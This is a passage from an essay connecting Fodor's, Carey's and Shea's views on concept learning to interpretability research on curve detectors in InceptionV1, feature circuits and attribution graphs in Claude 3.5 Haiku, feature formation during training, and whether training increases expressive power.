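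NETtalk's vowel patterns are not concepts, because they cannot be freely recombined the way concepts are when someone thinks that Anji loves Bryce and also that Bryce loves Anji. Shea uses "non-conceptual representation" for a state that can be correct or incorrect but has no parts with meanings of their own. For example, an animal might have a state that means roughly "there is a snake on the ground" without having separate representations of snakes or the ground.

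So NETtalk is a counterexample only to explanation by content. If that assumption is false, Fodor loses his reason for claiming that people cannot learn primitive concepts, but it doesn't follow that people learn concepts the way NETtalk forms its representations. An infant's ability to recognise John is closer to a concept than those representations are, though at first she may only be able to pick out his face.

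### Whether readable features weaken the argument

Shea draws his main examples from small networks. Since then, Olah and colleagues have found units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. If people can interpret what hidden units represent, distributed representations may be made of other representations after all.

Researchers no longer agree that they should look for features in single units. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: individual neurons, directions in activation space, components of circuits, and the elements that a second network learns in order to re-describe the first network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes the shift away from neurons to the fact that many of them respond to several unrelated things. This shift fits Shea's expectation that patterns would do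 the representing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats it as an open question which parts of a network carry content.

A readable feature may also fail to be a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that correlation alone can't determine whether a state represents dogs or "dogs, and horses in poor light". They cite Gröger and colleagues' finding that larger models contain more chance correlations between activations and properties of the input. Finding a direction that tracks a property is therefore only a first step toward showing that the network represents it.

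The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for representation, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts. A pattern must carry information about the input, the network must use it, and it must be able to misrepresent. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough for a complete theory of content. An untrained network can meet the first two criteria without meeting the third. Its hidden units correlate with properties of the input, and changing them changes the output, but if no particular output is the right one, nothing yet makes any hidden pattern a mistake.

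Even so, the claim that untrained units represent nothing depends partly on which theory of content one accepts. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person, created by accident when lightning strikes. On Shea's theory, Swampman's states have no settled content until he has interacted with the world and had some success and failure. By the same reasoning, a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of the trained NETtalk would represent nothing at first, although it would pronounce English just as well. Someone who thinks content depends only on how a system works now would disagree. The disagreement matters little for ordinary random weights, which produce no useful behaviour to explain.

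Shea allows that the units may already represent something, as long as that content doesn't explain how the new representation develops. Finding readable features in a network is therefore compatible with this part of his view. For example, if a vision network's early units have come to represent edges halfway through training, gradient descent still adjusts later weights according to how those units affect the error. The calculation doesn't use what the units represent.

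They count more against the claim that the new representations are not defined from old ones. If a curve unit adds up the outputs of line detectors arranged along an arc, what those detectors represent may determine what the curve unit represents, even though no reasoning led from lines to curves. A representation could then develop in the way Shea describes and still be the kind of combination that Fodor allowed.

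*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some of the units of analysis that influence a network's behaviour are products of two vectors (lists of numbers), one for an item and one for its role. If (1, 2) stood for Anji and (3, 1) for the one who loves, multiplying each number in the first list by each number in the second would give (3, 1, 6, 2), which would stand for Anji as the one who loves. The parts determine the content of the whole, as Fodor expected they would if connectionist representations were built from others. This structure does not explain where the vectors for Anji and the role came from. Fodor may be right about how trained networks build complex representations, and Shea about how the simplest ones arise.

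## How a vision network builds curve detectors from edge detectors

Ten units in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 each respond to curves at a different angle. They are probably the best-understood units in the network, and researchers have traced how their inputs build up from the pixels. This makes them a good case for testing whether a learned feature is just a combination of simpler ones.

### From pixels to curves

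Most units in the first layer respond either to a contrast between two colours or to an edge. The edge units are Gabor filters, whose weights form a band of positive values beside a band of negative ones. The two bands cancel out on an even patch of colour, but their total is large when an edge runs between them with the light side on the positive band.

If the light and dark sides swap places, the total is negative and the rectifier turns it into zero. But Gabor filters usually come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Suppose an edge gives the pair totals of 3 and −3, so their activations are 3 and 0. Swapping light and dark changes the activations to 0 and 3. A second-layer unit that adds the two activations gets 3 either way, so it responds to the edge whichever side is dark.

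Units in the third layer combine short edges into longer lines, corners and very small curves. About a quarter of these units detect lines. The fourth layer has early curve detectors, which also respond weakly to their preferred curve rotated by 180 degrees. The fifth layer has ten curve detectors, which don't respond to the rotated curve.

Each unit in the fourth layer connects to each unit in the fifth through a five-by-five grid of weights, with one weight for each position of the earlier detector. Olah and colleagues found that when both units respond most strongly to curves at the same angle, the positive weights lie along a curve. The later unit therefore adds up the responses to small pieces of curve along the path of a larger one. Early detectors for the opposite curve have negative weights at all these points, which probably explains why the weak response to opposite curves disappears.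 The whole pattern of weights rotates with the angle that each curve detector responds to.

This description omits the many small weights from other features to each curve detector, and the researchers don't understand what a lot of these do. It also omits a small intermediate set of units, with their own rectifiers, that the signals pass through. The researchers multiplied the weights before and after these units together as if the rectifiers were not there, so their formula only approximates the one the network computes.

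### A worked example

This invented example is much simpler than the real circuit. A curve unit receives input from three positions in a row. Each position has three line detectors, for lines at −30, 0 and +30 degrees, where a positive angle means the line rises to the right. The unit should respond to a shallow bowl, which slopes down on the left, is level in the middle and slopes up on the right. At each position, the detector for the line that fits the bowl has a weight of 1, and the other two have weights of −1. The unit adds a constant of −2 to the weighted sum and then applies a rectifier.

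| Image | Left | Middle | Right | Total with constant | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight level line | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Arch (the bowl upside down) | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Bowl with the right third hidden | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each position contains exactly one of the three lines, there are 27 possible arrangements, and only the bowl activates the unit. The weights therefore in effect define a bowl as a line at −30 degrees on the left AND a level line in the middle AND a line at +30 degrees on the right.

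Real detectors can be partly active. Suppose the bowl is a little too flat, so that the fitting detectors at the two ends have activations of 0.8 and the level detectors there have activations of 0.1. The ends contribute 0.7 each and the middle contributes 1, so the unit's activation is 2.4 − 2 = 0.4. If the bowl instead has the right shape but is faint, so that all three fitting detectors have activations of 0.8, the unit's activation is again 0.4, and units in later layers receive the same number from it in both cases.

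### Whether the units really detect curves

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the units in InceptionV1 detect curves. Two of them, which use artificial curves and rotated photographs, show that each unit responds most strongly to curves at one angle. Another uses feature visualisation, a technique that changes an image little by little to raise a unit's activation. For the curve units, the result is always a picture of curves. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, so the curves must cause the response rather than just accompany its cause.

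But the best artificial curves raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, a level that ordinary photographs hardly ever produce. A unit could respond to curves at that level and to something else most of the time.

To check this, one researcher hand-sorted more than 800 images that activated a single curve unit to different degrees, without seeing the activations. Nearly all the images with strong activations contained a curve at the right angle. Many of those with weak activations seemed not to, although some turned out to contain faint curves he had missed. The unit is active at only about 11% of image positions, usually weakly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of its total activation. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They may be right, but the remainder is large for a unit that supposedly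 has one meaning.

The units also respond more strongly to a drawn curve if short lines stick out from it at right angles, and nobody is sure why. Barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes shift the activation by several standard deviations, but colour and brightness make little difference.

Feature visualisation can also make a unit look more sophisticated than it is. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) studied AlexNet, an older image classifier. They removed the weights that mattered least to a chosen unit and checked whether its activations stayed the same. One unit had 12,864 small grids of weights leading to it, but with only 13 left, its activations on 2,000 images still closely tracked the originals. The strongest of the remaining weights showed that the unit mainly responds to a magenta dot to the right of centre, which is far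 simpler than its feature visualisation suggests.

This is why the arguments from weights matter. Olah and colleagues could see a plausible method of detecting curves in the curve units' incoming weights, and the outgoing weights led to units for circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. A unit that only seemed to detect curves would be unlikely to have both kinds of connections.

### A hand-written network

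The most demanding test was to build the detectors by hand. Olah's slides for the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) describe a five-layer network of hundreds of units that builds up to curve detectors. The researchers set its weights with a small Python program instead of training it. They used what they had learned about the method but did not copy the weights of InceptionV1.

The network has about 50,000 weights, but a short program can set them because many units are rotated copies of each other. Someone who can build a curve detector for one angle can rotate its pattern of weights to get the rest. The program first makes Gabor filters, then uses them to build rough lines, then clean lines and early curves, and finally curves.

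In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report that the hand-written detectors approximate the natural ones on drawn curves across a range of angles and radii. The hand-written detectors are less robust to changes in colour and texture. Some of the unexplained small weights in InceptionV1 may handle such changes.

The hand-written network is good evidence that the researchers understood the main method. If they had only made up an explanation to fit the weights they saw, the weights they wrote by hand would probably not have worked. The network also shows that someone can state how to detect curves in terms of only edges, weighted sums and rectifiers. But the researchers already had the concepts CURVE, ANGLE and ROTATION, so their success does not show that an untrained network could have stated it.

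### Whether the recipe is a definition

Whether the curve unit is a counterexample to Fodor depends on whether the earlier system could already express the unit's content and whether the contents of the unit's parts determine that content.

In the recipe, "earlier" describes a layer's position in the network, whereas Fodor was concerned with what a learner has at an earlier time. Training adjusts all the layers together, so InceptionV1 may never have had finished line detectors without also having curve detectors. In his talk, Olah listed how circuits develop during training as an open question. If line and curve detectors develop together, they are more like WEIGHT and DENSITY in Carey's account, which a student has to acquire at the same time, than like RED and SMALL, which a learner has before she defines a dax.

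The second point is more favourable to Fodor. In the worked example, the line detectors seem to fix what the curve unit represents, because the unit is active when, and only when, the three lines are in place. But the real recipe also includes the short lines at right angles, which have nothing to do with being a curve. One could say that the unit represents a slightly odd property that the recipe defines exactly, or that it represents curves and the recipe detects them imperfectly.

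The choice matters when the unit responds to something that is not a curve. In the worked example, three separate strokes at the right angles would fully activate the unit. That response is correct if the unit represents "three strokes at these angles", but a mistake if it represents a curve. On Shea's theory, the unit represents whatever explains why training shaped it as it did. That is probably the curve, since curves help to identify things such as clocks and wheels. So the recipe would not strictly be a definition.

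Fodor could reply that this makes little difference, because a curve is just a line whose direction changes steadily. Even if the recipe isn't the definition of a curve, a slightly better recipe would be. This reply seems right for curves, but it would be much harder to defend for dogs.

### Causes and constituents

Even an exact recipe would not settle whether the line detectors are parts of the curve representation or only its causes. Someone who thinks of a purple accordion uses the concept PURPLE as a constituent of that thought, and can conclude that the thing is purple. The curve unit has no constituents in this sense. An activation of 0.4 doesn't show whether the curve was flat or faint, or which lines the unit received. Later layers may still get information about the lines, but they get it from other units.

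The rest of the network uses only the curve unit's activation, which is a single number. A circle detector in the next layer would respond in the same way if something other than the line detectors had produced that activation. If one counted the whole circuit as the representation, including the line detectors, it would have parts with contents of their own, but those parts would affect the circle detector only through the curve unit's activation.

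The curve unit could be primitive in its structure and still have the same content as a combination of lines, so its lack of parts does not show that it adds to the network's expressive power. The name "dax" also has no parts, and it adds nothing to what a mind can express.

Fodor reasoned that because a primitive concept has no other concepts as parts, no combination of the learner's other concepts has the same content. The curve unit shows why this doesn't follow, at least for representations in general. A person who introduces the name "dax" normally has to state its definition first, but gradient descent can produce a unit with the content of a combination that is never stated anywhere in the network.

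The result poses little problem for Fodor. He doubted that anyone could define DOG or CARBURETOR, but visual shapes were always the easiest case for people who wanted to build concepts out of sensory ones. He could say that the network recombined features it already had and gained no expressive power.

Carey would probably accept that the network has learned, because its weights changed in response to relevant evidence. But she would regard the curve unit as perceptual, and it fits neither of her ways of acquiring new primitives. Unlike the bunting's stored stars, the unit had no predetermined role, because the weights from it to circle detectors also start out random and change during the same training. The network also does nothing like Quinian bootstrapping, because it has no set of symbols that it learns first and gives meaning to later.

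Shea's account of how representations develop fits the curve detector well, but his claim that new representations are not defined from older ones is less convincing here. The Gabor filters support that claim better because they develop directly from pixel values and random weights, without earlier learned features that could define them. A defender of Fodor could still say that an edge is just a difference between neighbouring pixels, and that the pixel values represent brightness from the start.

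### Ten curve features or one

Individual units may be the wrong thing to study. The ten curve detectors leave gaps at some angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for detectors at those angles with sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. Some of these directions matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves in the gaps.

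Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into two features that each respond to one of the curves, plus a third that still responds to both. When Gorton increased the penalty for using many features at once, the third feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the third was a fault of the method. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers the results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

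In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the units and the autoencoder features are both fragments of a single curve feature. They look for small groups of directions, which they call blocks, instead of single directions. In InceptionV1 they found one block that is active for curves at every angle. As a drawn curve rotates, the activations in the block move around a closed loop. The overall size of the activations shows how strongly a curve is present, and the position on the loop shows its angle.

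A little trigonometry shows how separate curve units could come from one loop. Suppose that θ is the angle of the curve in the image, and that the block contains the numbers cos θ and sin θ. A unit that prefers the angle φ can use cos φ and sin φ as its weights:

cos φ · cos θ + sin φ · sin θ = cos(θ − φ)

The total is 1 when the two angles match and falls to 0 when they are 90 degrees apart. Beyond 90 degrees it is negative, so the rectifier sets it to 0. Ten units with different values of φ would respond to ten different ranges of angles, even though they all took their input from the same loop.

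The real block also varies with 2θ and 3θ. The patterns for θ, 2θ and 3θ together account for 89% of its variation (59%, 18% and 12%). The pattern for 2θ is the same for a curve and its opposite, because turning the curve by 180 degrees changes 2θ by a full circle. Fel and colleagues think this explains the earlier units that also respond to opposite curves. The extra patterns could also make a unit more selective. For example, a unit that adds cos 2(θ − φ) to cos(θ − φ) is active only within 60 degrees of its preferred angle, instead of 90.

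A method designed to find groups of directions may find them even if they are unimportant to the network. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that any pattern can be broken down into enough waves of this kind, so they compared the curve block with a random baseline. They also tested the method on artificial data made from known shapes, where blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This is good evidence that the method can find such groups where they exist. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses the loop as a unit. Testing that would require experiments on what later layers do with the loop.

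If they are right, Shea was right to expect the representations to be patterns across a layer. The curve feature could still be definable, because each number in the block is a weighted sum of earlier activations. But AND and NOT would no longer be enough to define it, because a finite set of on-or-off features can distinguish only a finite number of angles, while the loop varies continuously. So anyone who says that the curve feature just combines simpler ones has to count weighted sums among the network's rules of combination.

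### Dog heads and cars

InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and many of its later units respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one dog-head circuit through four layers and found two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. At each step, units in one pathway inhibit those in the other. Both pathways then excite units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Within each pathway the position of the parts matters, so a unit for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck.

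Like the curve circuit, this circuit builds a detector from simpler features. Its earlier steps combine features such as snouts, eyes and fur in particular positions, and its last step works much like a logical OR. The network also seems to rely on this circuit. Olah reports that when the researchers removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

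But the recipe for head detectors is less complete than the one for curves. Some of the features that make up a head also excite the later head detectors without passing through either pathway. The parts are also less well understood. By Olah's count in 2020, the researchers understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well. They had covered about 80% of the early layers, so they must have understood fewer than 30% of the later units.

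The car circuit looks simpler. One unit responds to windows at the top of its part of the image and wheels at the bottom. Hamblin and colleagues object that picking out these few connections ignores all the others that lead to the unit, and that nobody had measured how much of its behaviour the simple version preserves. They also point out that one must still explain how earlier layers detect wheels.

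Their method measures what the simple version leaves out, although they used it mainly on AlexNet. In an AlexNet trained to use fewer connections, they examined 896 units in the last three convolutional layers. After they removed half of the grids leading to a unit, its activations still had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they kept only a fifth or less, the results varied widely. Some units worked well with a thousandth of their grids, but many others quickly stopped working as more were removed.

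A circle detector in AlexNet seems to combine separate detectors for arcs at different angles with a mechanism that rules out corners, much as one might define a circle by its parts. Hamblin and colleagues drew quarter-circles of many sizes and angles, and looked for the weights responsible for the unit's response to one of them. Those weights preserved the response to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but not to arcs at other angles. The weights for two different angles had less than a tenth of their grids in common. They also found that right-angled corners inhibited the unit.

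Other units are also built from earlier features but have no sensible definition. One AlexNet unit responds to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. To test whether the two have something in common that people had overlooked, Hamblin and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for each response. The two sets of weights shared early edge detectors but differed in later layers, and each set could preserve one response while losing the other. When the researchers divided the images at random into two mixed groups, the sets of weights for the two groups were nearly the same. So the unit seems to have two separate meanings.

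The definition "terrier face or metal cylinder" would fit the unit's behaviour, but the network probably does not represent this combination as a single property. The car feature in InceptionV1 raises the same problem. Olah and colleagues found that, in the layer after the car unit, the network spreads the feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together. An accurate recipe for one of these units would therefore define "dog or car", even though the network treats dogs and cars differently.

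Categories also differ in how much of the network they share. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the overlap between the circuits for different categories ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%. A few well-studied examples are therefore unlikely to show how networks build high-level features in general.

Newer methods describe such features in more detail, but they don't necessarily explain how a network builds them. Fel and colleagues also studied DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. One block responds to rabbits' faces, with different positions in the block for the nose and the eyes. Another follows the direction of sunlight across twelve 3D objects. On average, a block varied in about three dimensions, even when the researchers allowed it sixteen. These results come from the model's activations,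 not its weights, so they don't show how the network builds these features from earlier ones, as the weights do for curves.

Even a complete definition of a dog-head unit in terms of simpler features might capture only how dogs' heads look, since a realistic toy could fit it, just as a cardboard model could fit a description of how a chair looks. The evidence that networks define features from simpler ones is therefore strongest for shapes such as curves, and weakest for the kinds of things whose concepts Fodor and Carey both considered primitive.

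## Features built from features in language models

A language model is a network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and predicts what comes next by giving a probability for every possible next token. Language models are a better place than image classifiers to look for features that resemble concepts such as DOG, because people write about diseases, countries and opposites as well as things with a characteristic shape. But most single units in these models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers need other ways to find the features.

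### Finding the features

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the text, and every layer reads these lists and adds to them. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. These alternate with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's list separately, using units much like those in a vision network.

A hypothetical layer with two units can represent three features. Suppose that French text adds (1, 0) to the activations, a word about size adds (0, 1), and a question about opposites adds (−1, −1). Activations of (1, 1) are then most simply explained by French text and a word about size, since that takes only two active features. All three features could also produce (1, 1) if French and size were each twice as strong as opposites. If all three were equally strong, they would cancel to (0, 0), the same as if none were active.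 The layer can therefore represent the features reliably only if few are active at once.

The sparse autoencoders that Gorton used on InceptionV1 are small additional networks that learn such a list of directions. If each d is a direction and each f is the activation of one feature, a layer's activations x are roughly:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

There are more features than units, and training penalises both errors in the sum and the use of many features at once. A transcoder works similarly, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can replace the MLP's computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one. Their largest one has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active for an average token. They trained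 it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Researchers name a feature by reading texts that activate it.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues trace a feature to earlier ones by replacing the model's MLPs with transcoder features and running a single prompt. They fix the attention patterns, which determine where information moves, at the values the original model produced for that prompt, and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. Each feature's total input is then a weighted sum, like a curve unit's, with contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections.

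An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the tokens to the predicted word. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the ones with little influence on the prediction, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, which may not work the way the original does. The researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original. A graph also covers only one prompt, whereas the weights of a curve unit apply to every image. Ameisen and colleagues can calculate weights that hold across prompts for the connections between features, but they found most of these weights hard to understand.

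### From "petit" to a word for "large"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. For the French prompt, the graph has roughly these steps:

1. The word "contraire" ("opposite") reaches the model as several tokens. Together they activate features for opposites that do not depend on the language.
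2. On the token "petit", early features respond to the fact that the word is about small size.
3. At the end of the prompt, the features for opposites and small size lead to features that promote words for "large" in many languages.
4. Other features track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. Together with the features for "large", they lead to the French word.

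The researchers tested this by replacing one group of features at a time:

| Features removed | Features put in their place | What the model then produced |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Small size | Heat | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

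The features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. When the researchers put in the synonym features, the features for "large" became less active and the earlier features stayed the same, as the graph predicts. The researchers had labelled the features before they saw these results. This is good evidence that the three groups of features have separate functions and that the model can combine them in new ways.

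However, the synonym features needed six times their normal activation, which suggests they are only part of what the model uses. The overlap between languages is also incomplete. Of the 27 features the researchers counted as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs.

### What the graphs leave unexplained

The graph does not explain the most interesting step, from "opposite" and "small" to "large", because the method holds attention fixed and the features for opposites seem to work here by changing what the attention layers attend to. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their method. The same problem arises with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that the model attended to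 that word because it followed "Aunt".

The graphs miss a lot even apart from attention. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes they published capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a smaller, 18-layer model entirely on transcoder features, it predicted the same next token as the original for half of the prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest ones. In one representative graph, they could trace 61% of the influence on the prediction back to the tokens, while the rest began at corrections, which nobody can interpret.

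The features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Larger transcoders tend to produce narrower features, so the method partly determines how general a feature seems.

### Recipes that are not definitions

In the curve circuit, the line detectors nearly define what the later unit represents, but language models contain features whose inputs do not look like definitions. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

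So the Texas features affect the answer, and on this prompt they depend on the Dallas features. But Dallas is not part of the meaning of TEXAS, since someone could have the concept without having heard of the city. In another graph, features for a stiff neck activate features for meningitis, and these lead the model to suggest asking the patient about a rash. A stiff neck is evidence of meningitis, but it does not define the disease. Finding every input to these features would better explain how the model arrives at a diagnosis, but it would not provide a definition of meningitis.

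These inputs are more like a sustaining mechanism than a definition, so the meningitis features are a better candidate than the curve unit for a representation that is not a combination of earlier ones. A defender of Fodor could object that a model trained on text represents only how people write about meningitis, and that this might be definable from words. Attribution graphs do not show whether the features represent meningitis itself or only how people write about it.

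A list of the words that activate the antonym features, such as "opposite" and "contraire", leaves out what the features do, which is to help the model get from "small" to "large" or from "hot" to "cold". If this role is part of their content, a recipe that mentions only their inputs is incomplete. Olah and colleagues could write a curve detector by hand because they knew how its inputs produced the response. The graph for opposites leaves out the attention step, so it could not support a similar test.

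Claude 3.5 Haiku's general features for harmful requests fit Fodor's picture better. They receive input from features for particular dangers, such as backdoors into computer systems. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned about these dangers during its main training on text, and that later training as an assistant connected them into something more general. The result could be defined as a combination, "a request involving this danger, or that one, or that one".

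The evidence about when refusal features form is indirect. Transcoders trained only on text like that used in pretraining contained very few features for refusing requests. But such transcoders would tend to miss features that are active only in conversations, no matter when the model acquired them. Researchers have to examine the model during training to find out when features form.

### Following features through training

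Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Fitting a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint makes features hard to follow, because autoencoders that start from different random numbers learn partly different features, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out. A crosscoder instead fits a single list of features to several checkpoints, so the features don't need to be matched afterward. Each feature has one activation for a given piece of text, but its direction can differ between checkpoints.

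The length of a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present. If the length is 1 at an early checkpoint and 3 at a later one, the later checkpoint's share is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. A share close to 1 means the feature formed almost entirely between the two checkpoints.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders to follow features through the main training of language models. Most features began to form around the same point, and more complex patterns emerged later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a similar order between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training in Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. More abstract grammatical features replaced detectors for particular tokens, and this shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

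Complex features tend to appear later in training, but the order alone does not show that the model builds them from simpler ones. Complex patterns may be rarer in text, so the model must train on more text to learn them. Complex features may also reduce the training error less, in which case gradient descent would learn them later even if they used none of the earlier features.

The abstract features replaced the token detectors, so the detectors cannot be part of the finished features, although they may have helped those features form during training. If they did, the detectors would help explain how the abstract features developed but would not define them. Shea thinks new representations develop in much the same way.

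Ge and colleagues report causal connections between the development of features and the model's performance, but not between one feature and another. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) comes closer to addressing whether features are built from other features. It tracks features by the pattern of inputs that activate them. Many features appear and disappear early in training, but some early ones last and come to carry out a disproportionate share of the model's computation. The study tests how much the model depends on these early features and traces how later structure forms around them.

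In this study, the activation patterns of broad features contain those of narrower ones. If a model learns the broad features first, it may form some later features by dividing them. That would be closer to Carey's account of how a child separates weight from density than to how a curve detector combines lines.

To test directly whether a model builds a complex feature from a simpler one, researchers could block the simple feature throughout training and check whether the complex one still forms. They would also have to check whether the model had formed a substitute for the blocked feature, and confirm that they had blocked the right thing, since crosscoder features only approximate what a network has learned, as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) warns.

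### Whether the features are open to general use

Someone with the concept FRANCE can use it to think about France's capital, language or continent. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have representations that many processes can use. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

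For each token in a model's vocabulary, the Jacobian lens finds a direction in a middle layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token. It measures how a small change to those activations would affect the final layer, now or later in the text, averages this over a thousand prompts, and calculates the directions from the result. The J-space is the set of combinations of a few such directions.

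In one example, the researchers repeated the question about opposites, asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". They found directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" active in the middle layers. When they swapped these for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

The researchers' main test of general use was making the same swap in different prompts. When they replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about France. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the correct answer for the new word in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Many failures involved words whose directions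 were only weakly active before the swap, so the method may have missed the representation the model was using.

Other processes do not use the J-space even when they need the same information. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model said the language was French when asked to name it, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. This resembles Shea's example of hearing /r/ and /l/ without having concepts of them.

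The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. To test whether this part matters more than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues used questions with an unstated middle step, such as one that requires the model to work out that a country is China. They built a representation of the middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the J-space fixed.

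Anthropic's researchers did this work on the company's own models. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. They mention in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that the research was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that outsiders can use the method but does not replicate the main experiments. The lens covers only concepts that match a single token, and it selects directions for their connection to words, so it may miss representations that are generally available but hard to name.

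The directions for countries come much closer to concepts than the curve unit does, because the model can use one of them to answer several kinds of question, which is part of the rich role in inference that Carey requires. To meet the generality constraint, the model would also have to represent two countries at once and be able to exchange their roles, as in "France borrowed money from China" and "China borrowed money from France". Replacing France with China throughout a prompt does not test this.

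## Whether training increases expressive power, and in which sense

Training gave InceptionV1 curve detectors and gave Claude 3.5 Haiku features for Texas and meningitis. Whether either network can now express more than it could with random weights depends on which of three senses of "expressive power" one uses.

One is the function class, meaning everything the network could compute under some setting of its weights. Training does not change it.

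A second sense of expressive power is what a network's later layers can compute from the features its earlier layers have now. Training does change this, and a network with two inputs is enough to show how. The third sense is practical reach, which is what a system can express within its limits of size, memory or time.

### A new term for the readout

Suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each either 0 or 1. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, plus a constant:

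r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Like a single unit, this readout can't compute exclusive-or, whatever its weights. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) illustrate why in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*. If the four inputs are the corners of a square, no straight line separates the two corners that should give 1 from the two that should give 0.

Now add a hidden unit that computes AND, h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the readout use h as well as the inputs. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2h is exclusive-or:

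| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The readout is still a weighted sum, but it includes a new term, h, which no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ could replace. The network as a whole has not gained expressive power, because the weights that produce h were always among its possible settings.

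Suppose the hidden unit was ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂) before training. The sum inside the brackets is never negative for these inputs, so the rectifier never changes it, and the unit is just another weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. A readout that uses this unit still can't compute exclusive-or, whatever its own weights are, but it can once training has turned the unit into h.

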